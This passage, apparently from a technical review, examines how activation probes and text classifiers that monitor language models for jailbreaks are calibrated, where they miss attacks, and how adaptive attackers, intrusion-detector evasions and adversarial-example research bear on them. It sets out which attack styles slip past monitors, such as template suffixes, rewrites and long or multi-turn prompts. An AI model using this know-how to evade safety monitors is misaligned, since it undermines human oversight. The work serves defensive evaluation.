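For an FPR of 5%, the developer sets the threshold at the score that 95% of the calibration prompts fall below. Suppose harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and real users' prompts score half a standard deviation higher than the calibration prompts. The 5% threshold then flags 12.6% of real users' prompts, a 1% threshold flags 3.4%, and a 0.1% threshold flags 0.48%. The ratio of the actual rate to the intended rate grows as the threshold gets stricter, from 2.5 to almost 5.

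Attacks can differ from the test set too, which changes the true-positive rate (TPR).

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured both effects on four detectors that use a model's internals. One is an ordinary linear probe. Another, MTK, compares a prompt's activations layer by layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal, and GradSafe compares gradients, the adjustments that training on a prompt would make to the model's weights. They also included a baseline that uses only perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They tested all five on four chat models, using twelve families of published jailbreaks that included persuasive rewrites and translations into Zulu.

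Each threshold was set to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The false positive rate was then measured on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat that real users wrote to a chatbot.

| Model | MTK: FPR on real prompts | Linear probe: FPR on real prompts | Linear probe: attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Linear probe: attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
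|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

*Attacks caught are averages over the twelve families.*

For MTK and the linear probe, the gap arises partly because their harmless reference or training examples included other Dolly prompts. The Dolly prompts used to set the threshold therefore scored unusually low, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. The small sample doesn't explain the gap. A threshold set on 200 prompts is rough, but chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms.

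Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the FPR back to roughly 5% but lowered detection rates, as the last two columns show. The linear probe's 95.4% detection rate on Llama-2 had depended on a threshold that raised about four times as many false alarms as intended.

### High AUROC, almost no detection

Recalibration also showed that the detectors missed almost all attacks from some families. They did worst on SAA, which puts a harmful request into a fixed template and adds a suffix. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught one attack in 500 (a TPR of 0.002).

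Both figures can be true because the SAA prompts have nearly identical scores. They outscore most harmless prompts but fall just short of the threshold. On Llama-2, loosening the threshold slightly would have raised detection of SAA from 11% to 100%, while raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The original SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more with different requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these new prompts with the SAA suffix and 96.9% without it.

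MTK's method offers a likely explanation. It sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and computes the average rank of the nearest harmless ones. If $m_j$ malicious references come before the $j$-th nearest harmless one, the average over the nearest $k$ is

$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j.$$

A large $r$ means that many malicious references are close to the prompt. On three of the four models, however, fewer malicious references ranked ahead of the harmless neighbours for SAA prompts than for ordinary harmless prompts. MTK measures how unusual the pattern of $r$ is across the layers, in either direction, so it still scores SAA prompts as somewhat unusual, which is enough for a high AUROC but not enough to trigger an alarm.

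At a stricter false positive rate of 1%, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. The perplexity baseline had an average AUROC below 0.6, yet it caught every SAA prompt on three of the models because the suffixes are such unusual text. A monitor that performs poorly on average can therefore catch attacks that a better one misses.

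### Moving the gap to another family

Tehabsim and colleagues tried to close such a gap in MTK by replacing 200 of its malicious references with SAA-style prompts, which are examples of the missed attack. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts instead. They reset the threshold each time for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Model | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-style references | Other families caught: control | Other families caught: SAA-style references |
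|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new references fixed the problem on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but results elsewhere worsened by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2 they helped with no visible downside, and on Mistral they worsened all the results. The references change the scores of harmless prompts as well as attacks, so the threshold also moves, and an attack family that used to clear it may no longer do so. A developer who retests only the family being fixed would miss this.

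Small irregularities in the data can also affect measured performance. On Llama-2, three badly formatted prompts in the malicious pool often ranked close to SAA prompts, and MTK's AUROC for SAA rose with the number of these three prompts in the reference bank. The random seeds in MTK's released configuration also ranked first or second out of about 50 by average AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but published results from a single configuration may well be better than those from a typical run.

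These experiments are only a rough guide to the monitors that large companies run. The four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are several generations old. The linear probe was trained on 1,600 examples, while Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their Claude probes on about 70,000. The harmless test sets were also small. Many of the missed attacks may also have been harmless in practice. In a manual check of 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harm that someone could act on. The reference swaps were done on MTK, so it is unclear how far an ordinary probe would show the same trade-off.

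### Long prompts, conversations and known jailbreaks

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested probes on a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the right design can prevent some of these failures. They set every probe's threshold on short prompts and then tested the probe on other kinds of input. The long-context attacks hid a request for help with a cyberattack among code repositories. The multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious over several messages. The researchers also tested known jailbreaks by applying publicly available methods to their short attacks.

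| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
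| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

All six monitors look similar on short attacks, but those results don't show that two of them will miss almost every attack in a long prompt.

The mean and attention probes fail on long prompts because of the dilution described in the first section. The selected probe avoids this without training on any long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts works about as well but takes 22 times the computing resources, largely because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory.

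Pooling rules that take a maximum can instead raise too many false alarms. The moving-average probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations. A 900,000-token prompt gives the probe 900,000 chances to produce a high score, far more than the short prompts the researchers used to set its threshold. Another of their maximum-based probes flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the probes would then miss some of the additional attacks they catch.

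Multi-turn attacks remain a problem even for the selected probe, although its training data included some conversations. Surprisingly, it missed a smaller share of attacks written as known jailbreaks than of the same attacks in plain form, possibly because the probe also responds to the jailbreak wording itself. But another good probe, an early design from Google's automated program-search system AlphaEvolve, missed 9% of plain attacks and 42% of jailbroken ones.

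### Do probes learn harm or the style of a dataset?

A probe can use anything in the activations that separates its two classes, whether or not it relates to harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly pick up on the form of an instruction and on trigger words. They trained classifiers on one harmless and one malicious dataset at a time, using at most 500 examples from each. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets, but the classifiers caught between 0% and 43% of requests in two unfamiliar malicious datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench.

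A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases also usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the familiar datasets, so a classifier can do well on such a test without detecting harm itself.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite malicious requests to keep their grammar but remove their harmful content. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten requests to change their form as well, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent but alarmingly worded questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

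These controls show clearly what those particular probes had learned. They are weaker evidence about probes in general, because the training data did little to make the probes learn anything else. If the harmful examples share a form that the harmless ones lack, a probe can separate them by form alone. When asked directly, the same language models correctly classified at least 96% of the original prompts as harmful or harmless, so they can make the distinction that the probes failed to use.

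*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests this explanation more directly. Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and ordinary instructions, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic and similar wording but differed in whether the requested action was harmful. AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Training on matched pairs restored the probes' ability to separate the two in all three models where he tried it, so the activations contained the necessary information, but probes trained on the original data hadn't learned to use it.

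### Holding out whole datasets

More varied training data helps, but probes still do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, trained each probe on 17 of them, and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in a conventional test to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. These AUROCs pool scores from many separately trained probes, so some of the drop may come from differences in the scale of each probe's scores.

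The results for single datasets don't have this problem. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included examples from the Enron email archive, and 17.4% when it didn't. A company that ran such a probe on its employees' email for the first time might see a similar jump in wrongly flagged emails.

Comparing Fomin's probes with those of Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much varied training data helps. Both groups used the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues' narrowly trained probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the training set, and 8% or 29% of HarmBench. Fomin's caught 91% and 43%, again without having seen either dataset. The setups differ in other ways, but broader training probably explains much of the improvement. Fomin's probes still missed more than half of HarmBench.

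One reason is that most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the label right by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples and removing the directions in activation space that identify the dataset. None closed the gap, and removing those directions made performance slightly worse, which suggests that they overlap with the directions that carry information about harm.

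Text classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar data. In Fomin's comparison, one dedicated detector flagged 82% of harmless prompts, and another caught none of the plain harmful requests. A probe's poor generalisation is not in itself a reason to prefer a text classifier.

### What better data can repair

The strongest objection to these studies is that they tested probes trained on a few hundred academic examples, which nobody should deploy. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on about a million labelled chunks, and more than half of the conversations came from deployment data. With its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test conversations and only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection.

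A stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless requests, matched its target less closely on harder material, flagging 2.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests. The rate on coding sessions also missed its target, but a low rate is less of a problem because an operator serving only programmers could lower the threshold and catch more attacks. Detection was still improving when the researchers ran out of data, and they leave open whether the probe would work as well on other deployed systems.

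Adding an instruction to the input can also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) append an instruction that asks the model to classify the user's prompt as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end. The system then discards this extra computation, so the user's answer doesn't change. The table shows detection rates at an FPR of 1%, averaged over nine datasets not used to train the probes.

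| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 35% |

These average gains are large for a 29-token addition, but detection rates vary widely between datasets. With the instruction, the Gemma probe caught 84% of AdvBench and 4% of Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a model reveal a password.

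### Recalibrating on live traffic

False alarms are easier to control than misses. An operator can set the threshold to flag the top-scoring 0.1% of recent traffic, without labelling any of it. When attacks are rare, this limits the FPR to about 0.1%, so it would have prevented the excess false alarms in the Dolly experiment.

The limit on a probe's false-alarm rate holds only while new traffic resembles the old. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Gao ran each task ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe run triggered the probe. Based on the calibration tasks, the false-alarm rate on similar tasks should have been at most 8.9%, with 95% confidence. On new tasks from the same benchmark, it was 18.7% (14 of 75). If the new tasks had been like the calibration tasks,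 a rate that high would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

Automatic recalibration can also hide an attack campaign. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks and raises 500 false alarms per million exchanges. If a campaign then brings 1,000 attacks per million, the monitor would raise 1,400 alarms at the old threshold. If the service automatically raises the threshold to bring the total back to 500 alarms, the monitor can catch at most half the attacks. Keeping the threshold fixed until someone has checked why the alarms increased would be safer.

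When harmful and harmless requests have overlapping scores, moving the threshold can't reduce both misses and false alarms. That takes better scores. Schwarz chose a new threshold for each probe using some of his matched pairs and tested it on the others. The average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still between 23% and 33%.

An operator also can't tell from live traffic how many attacks the new threshold misses. To estimate that, the operator needs a collection of known attacks, scored separately by family at the threshold in use. Leaving each family out of training in turn and testing on it gives some idea of how the probe will handle a new family, but only if the new family is no more unusual than those in the collection.

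## What happened when network intrusion detectors met attackers who adapted?

Axelsson's calculation assumes a fixed detection rate, but an attacker who understands the detector can lower it. The longest record of attackers doing this comes from intrusion detection, where companies were already selling automated detectors in the 1990s.

Intrusion detectors work in one of two ways. A signature-based detector compares activity with a list of known attacks. In the 1990s, for example, detectors searched web traffic for "phf", the name of a vulnerable program. Such a detector misses any attack that isn't on its list. An anomaly-based detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. It can in principle catch a new attack, but it also raises false alarms, because plenty of harmless activity is unusual.

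A network-based intrusion detector reads copies of the traffic between computers, while a host-based detector reads the records of the computer it protects. A text classifier that guards a language model resembles a network-based detector, and a probe resembles a host-based one.

### When the detector and the target read traffic differently

Computers send data over the internet in small packets, which the receiving machine puts back together. A network-based detector has to predict which packets that machine will accept and how it will reassemble them. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) argued that it can't do this reliably. Operating systems differ in which faulty packets they accept, and a machine short of memory drops packets it would normally keep. The detector and the target can therefore reconstruct different messages from the same traffic, and an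 attacker can exploit the difference.

The researchers tested four popular products using variations on one well-known web attack. All four recognised the attack in its plain form, but a skilled attacker could evade them all completely. None recognised it in any test that involved splitting packets into smaller pieces, which networks do routinely. The results don't rank the products, because one was still in beta and the researchers could run only some of the tests on another.

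Many of the faults were minor bugs that the vendors could easily fix. Others had no obvious solution unless the detector had a second source of information about which packets the target accepted.

Ptacek and Newsham also warned about automatic responses. Several products could block an address that seemed to be attacking, but an attacker could forge a legitimate user's address and get that user blocked. Chat services know which account sent a message, which makes such forgery harder. But much of the text in a conversation comes from elsewhere, such as a web page or a log file. Hugging Face's analysts ran into this problem by accident with the commands in their attack log.

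Defenders responded by trying to remove the ambiguity. In 2001, Handley, Kreibich and Paxson proposed a "normaliser", a device in the traffic's path that rewrites ambiguous packets so that the detector and the target process them the same way. This works because protocols have written specifications, which let engineers list most of the ambiguities and resolve each one.

### A test built on artificial traffic

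In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military research agency that had funded many of them. It was the most comprehensive comparison up to that time. Because real traffic is private and real attacks are sensitive, the laboratory simulated an air force base's network. In 1998 it inserted about 300 attacks into ten weeks of artificial background traffic.

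McHugh's most serious criticism of the test, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), was that nobody had shown that the detectors would raise as many false alarms on real traffic as on artificial traffic. Real traffic is full of malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software, many of which look like attacks. The published descriptions of the artificial traffic don't mention any attempt to include these. McHugh concluded that the false-alarm results deserved little weight until someone had made that comparison. Probe thresholds set on curated prompts had a similar problem in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests.

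There was also too little traffic. It averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days McHugh sampled, while an engineering school with about 1,000 workstations and servers produced roughly 10,000. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, and McHugh estimated that the daily number could be ten to a hundred times higher with realistic traffic.

DARPA wanted a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but didn't specify the unit. A published rate means little without one. Suppose a day's traffic consists of 100,000 packets in 1,000 connections, and a detector raises ten false alarms. Its rate is 0.01% of packets or 1% of connections, so it either beats the target tenfold or misses it tenfold. McHugh's answer was to measure the rate per decision the detector makes. This is awkward for a streaming probe, which decides at every token. If exchanges average 1,000 tokens, false alarms on 0.1% of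 exchanges amount to only about one alarm per million tokens.

The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The 1998 data contained 64 scans and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, while scans were by far the most common hostile activity in practice. An overall detection rate depends on this mix, so it is weak evidence of performance on real networks. The attacks were concentrated on a few machines, and a participant could have cut false alarms by ignoring the other machines, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing so.

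For the 1999 evaluation, the laboratory added new attacks, stealthier versions of old ones and some training data without attacks. It also had the participants explain their detectors' mistakes, which McHugh thought much more useful than the scores. Many of the missed attacks were easy to fix, because the developers had deliberately left some attacks and protocols uncovered. The false alarms were more worrying because it was unclear whether any detector could avoid them. The participants attributed them to normal variation in traffic and to harmless activity that looked like an attack.

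In both years, the research systems were very poor at detecting new attacks. McHugh accepted this result without reservation because it hardly depended on the background traffic or the scoring. The laboratory stopped running the evaluation in this form after 1999, but other researchers kept using the data for years.

### Attacks that look normal

A host-based detector avoids the gap that Ptacek and Newsham described, because it monitors the protected machine's behavior through the operating system. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed that an attacker may still be able to evade it.

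Wagner and Soto studied pH, an anomaly-based detector that watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. During training, pH records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use. Afterwards it counts the runs that aren't in its records and slows the program down as they accumulate. Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server for two days, and then they chose a published attack on that server more or less at random. pH detected the attack in its original form.

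They then searched for a version of the attack made up entirely of runs that pH considered normal. At first there was none, even when they allowed any number of harmless calls in between, because the attack relied on calls that the server never normally made. But the intruder could do without those calls and still end up with a hidden administrator account. Once they were removed, the search found a sequence of more than a hundred calls, only eight of which did the damage. It contained no unfamiliar runs, so no alarm threshold would have caught it.

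The exercise took a few hours once they had written the search program. It worked because pH, like most detectors of the time, recorded the order of the calls but not their contents, so it could not distinguish opening a harmless file from opening the password file.

This is one attack on one program. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against a detector similar to pH but stricter, and never ran the new version against a live machine protected by pH. They also assumed that the attacker knew how pH worked and could closely guess its records of normal behaviour. They concluded that the risk exists, but that they had too little evidence to tell how large it is.

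The published attack suggests that attackers adapt in practice. It included a step for escaping a common containment measure, and Wagner and Soto found the same step in many unrelated attack scripts. Once a defence becomes widespread, script writers build a way around it into their tools, so even attackers who don't understand the defence can get past it.

Wagner and Soto advised designers to check the contents of calls as well as their order, and to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Later detectors did check the contents, which made this kind of mimicry harder.

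### Why operators rarely used machine learning

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but hardly any were in use. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson gave several reasons, of which evasion was a minor one. They argued that machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its training examples, while an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks unlike any in its training data. Errors also do far more harm than in, say, product recommendation. Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network. An alarm that only marks traffic as unusual leaves the analyst to work out whether anything is wrong. Researchers also had little realistic data to test on.

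Sommer and Paxson thought most attackers wouldn't make the effort to exploit the details of a learned detector, so evasion mattered less to an ordinary company than to one with determined enemies. Operators meanwhile kept relying mostly on signatures, which at least identified the attack that had matched. Sommer and Paxson recommended giving machine learning a narrow task rather than abandoning it, being clear about which attackers one wants to stop, and finding out what the detector has actually learned.

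Some of this criticism doesn't apply to probes. Because a probe's training examples include attacks, it doesn't have to flag everything unfamiliar, and its task is usually as narrow as Sommer and Paxson recommended. But a probe's score comes without an explanation, and a new family of jailbreaks may well be unlike any of the training examples.

### Detectors that read a neural network's inner layers

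The closest precedent for probes comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. After years of failing to build classifiers that resist such images, researchers tried to detect them instead.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors. Six did much worse than their designers believed they would against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each detector, they could evade all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

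Three of the ten read the inner layers of the network they protected, as a probe does:

| Detector | Strong attack not aimed at it | Attack aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network reading an inner layer | Caught 81% of attacks, flagged 28% of ordinary images | Evaded, with changes still too small to see |
| Linear classifiers reading a compressed form of several layers | Flagged 92% or more of ordinary images | Unnecessary |
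| Comparison of the last hidden layer with that of training images | Worked on handwritten digits, failed on small colour photographs | Evaded on digits, with changes people could begin to notice |

*Results from Carlini and Wagner.*

The linear classifiers are the most similar to a linear probe. In their designers' own test, the first one caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms, but that test used an older and weaker attack. The small neural network had also caught 99% of simple attacks. These good results therefore depended on which attacks the designers chose.

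Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who didn't have the detector. They trained a substitute for the small neural network on separate data and designed attacks against it. Of these attacks, 84% also evaded the real detector, and 98% did when the attackers accepted somewhat larger changes to the image. Keeping the detector secret therefore gave little protection, although these attackers still had full access to the image classifier it guarded.

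Researchers therefore began testing their defences against adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, knowing how the defence works.

 

The share of published defences that had been tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

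In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, some of them detectors, and got around every one. Almost all had passed adaptive tests by their designers, but the designers had often reused attacks that broke earlier defences without adapting them to the new ones. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original tests. Tramèr and colleagues also found that an altered image can match a natural image's values at an inner layer, which defeats many detectors. A detector that reads inner layers is therefore not necessarily robust, at least for images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of proposed and broken defences as ongoing.

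### How far the analogy holds

A text classifier must predict from the prompt alone how the guarded model will interpret it. If the classifier is smaller than the model, it may fail to decode a disguised prompt that the model can decode. A probe reads the activations the model computed from that prompt, so it has the second source of information that the network detectors Ptacek and Newsham studied lacked.

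But pH had an accurate record of the target's behaviour too, and it failed because it ignored most of what was in that record. A linear probe also ignores a great deal. A change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the activations leaves its score exactly the same whenever

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}=0.$$

In a layer of width 4,096, this holds for changes in 4,095 independent directions. But the attacker can't set the activations directly and has to find a text that produces them. Finding a suitable input is much easier with images than with words, because the attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount.

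Attackers who want dangerous help also have a harder task than those who attack image classifiers, because they need a correct and usable answer rather than just a wrong label. The model probably can't write that answer without representing the subject somewhere in its activations. Wagner and Soto's attacker faced a similar constraint, which ruled out the original attack but not a different attack with the same result. How much the constraint protects a language model likewise depends on how many different answers would serve the attacker's purpose.

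Language gives attackers more ways to disguise their requests than network protocols do. No specification defines the standard way to ask a question, so nobody can build a normaliser that removes every ambiguity. An operator could have a model rewrite each prompt in plain language, but the rewriting might distort honest requests or leave attacks disguised. Harmless prompts vary just as much, so it is hard to follow Wagner and Soto's advice to define normal behaviour narrowly.

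Customers installed intrusion detectors on their own networks, and an attacker could get a copy and experiment on it in private. The provider of a hosted model keeps the monitor, so attackers see only whether an answer arrives, and the provider can record every attempt. The provider can also replace the monitor for all users at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. These advantages don't extend to open-weight models, which attackers can study in private.

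The lessons about testing carry over best, because they don't depend on packets or pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends trying several attacks on each input and counting the defence as beaten if any of them works. Suppose three kinds of jailbreak each get past a monitor on 30% of requests. Reported separately, they suggest that it stops 70% of attacks. If their successes are independent, an attacker who can try all three gets through on

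$$1-0.7^3\approx 66\%$$

of requests, so the monitor stops only about a third.

The same paper adds that if developers change a defence after testing it, the next adaptive attack must account for the change. A provider that updates its monitor every month would therefore need new attacks every month. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this work, because no single strategy beat all thirteen defences and each attack needed careful tuning.

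## How well do probes hold up against attackers who adapt?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from fixed collections of attacks. Attackers who adapt to a monitor can do better, and how much better depends on what they can see. If a service only logs its alarms, they see nothing. If it responds to an alarm by refusing, switching to a weaker model or cutting an answer short, they learn that they set one off, and with a streaming monitor they also learn roughly where. Some tests give attackers more access, letting them read the monitor's score or study the model's weights.

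Nearly all the evidence comes from developers testing their own defences. Such tests often miss attacks that an outsider would find, as Tramèr and colleagues found with image classifiers.

### Attacks made without feedback

Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short requests for cyberattack help to make their purpose less obvious. It had one try at each request and got no feedback on whether the monitor had caught the rewrite. But the researchers had already used feedback to tune its instructions, which raised the attack success rate from 20% to 26%. An attack counted as successful only if it passed the monitor and drew an answer at least as harmful as one from a Gemini model without safety training.

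The final test set contained 431 rewritten requests:

| Monitor | Plain short attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Same design, set for fewer false alarms | 16.7% | 69.6% | 0.2% |
| Same design, scoring single tokens instead of windows | 8.1% | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
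| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of plain attacks, but the probe missed 183 of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 89. That gap is far too large to be chance. A small change in how the probe combines its token scores removed most of the gap, so it isn't a fixed property of probes. The change also raised the false alarm rate on harmless security questions from 6.7% to 12.8%.

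Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite recent work arguing that doing so may be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

### Attackers who see whether they were blocked

In earlier experiments, Kramár and colleagues gave the attacking model ten turns at each of 100 requests. After each turn, the model learned whether it had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The feedback didn't help. Repeating the first turn ten times, with no memory of earlier failures, would have succeeded more often.

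Repetition alone can help a great deal. If each try succeeds 20% of the time on every request, the chance that at least one of ten tries works is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

If 20% of requests always work and the rest never do, the figure stays at 20%. The real value is probably somewhere in between. Each blocked attempt also raises an alarm that the provider may be able to use later. The attacker was a 2025 model, and newer models may well learn more from the same feedback.

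To test Anthropic's monitors, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave human red-teamers access to the guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $35,000 for a single strategy that would get the questions answered. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, under an automated marking scheme, it got more than five of the eight questions answered at least half as well as a model without safeguards would answer them.

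| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with a probe. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions to the required standard, whereas four attacks on the older design did.

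The system with a probe has the lowest rate in the table, but that rate rests on a single vulnerability. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, we should expect

$$\lambda = 198{,}000\times\frac{5}{569{,}000}\approx 1.74$$

vulnerabilities. If they turn up independently at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding one or none is

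$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)\approx 48\%.$$

The counts are too small to rank the systems. A result this good would happen about half the time even if adding the probe had made no difference. At the older design's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%.

The large number of attempts also makes the test look more thorough than it was. Attempts came in at about 114 an hour, so many were probably small variations on one idea or came from scripts, and we learn much less from them than we would from 198,000 separate ideas.

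Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also changed the rules before testing the two cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with marking schemes, and shifted rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. The two cascades are therefore the fairest pair to compare, and the 48% chance comes from that comparison.

The one vulnerability in the system with a probe took 30 hours to find. The researchers note that no other system had such a long minimum discovery time. But the minimum of 13 times will usually be shorter than a single time, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

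Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention this in a footnote and don't say whether the same experts tried the system with a probe. So a clean result from the bounty programme doesn't show that a system can withstand the most capable attackers.

During development and red-teaming, the team found that bugs in the infrastructure around the classifier could act as jailbreaks, which even a perfect classifier would not prevent.

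### Attackers who see the score or the weights

A monitor's score gives an attacker more information than a refusal, because it shows whether a change to the prompt helped even when the monitor still blocks the prompt. Hosted services don't normally show users this score, and there is little evidence about attackers who can see it. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) considers both an attacker who can query its detector's score and one who has the weights.

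In a simplified version of the test with weights, the detector still caught all 20 attacks. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. The average score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and it would have had to fall below 0 to avoid an alarm, so the attack may have been too weak to test the detector.

In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how any change to a prompt affects its activations. The attacker usually knows the monitor too. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK, the detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts at every layer. The paper tested MTK and four earlier detectors against attacks designed with full knowledge of each detector, setting every threshold for a false-positive rate of about 5%.

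| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught, Llama-2 | Adapted attacks caught, Llama-2 | Adapted attacks caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect (signs of refusal in the activations) | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP (learned "safe" region of the activations) | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF (small neural network on the last layer) | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

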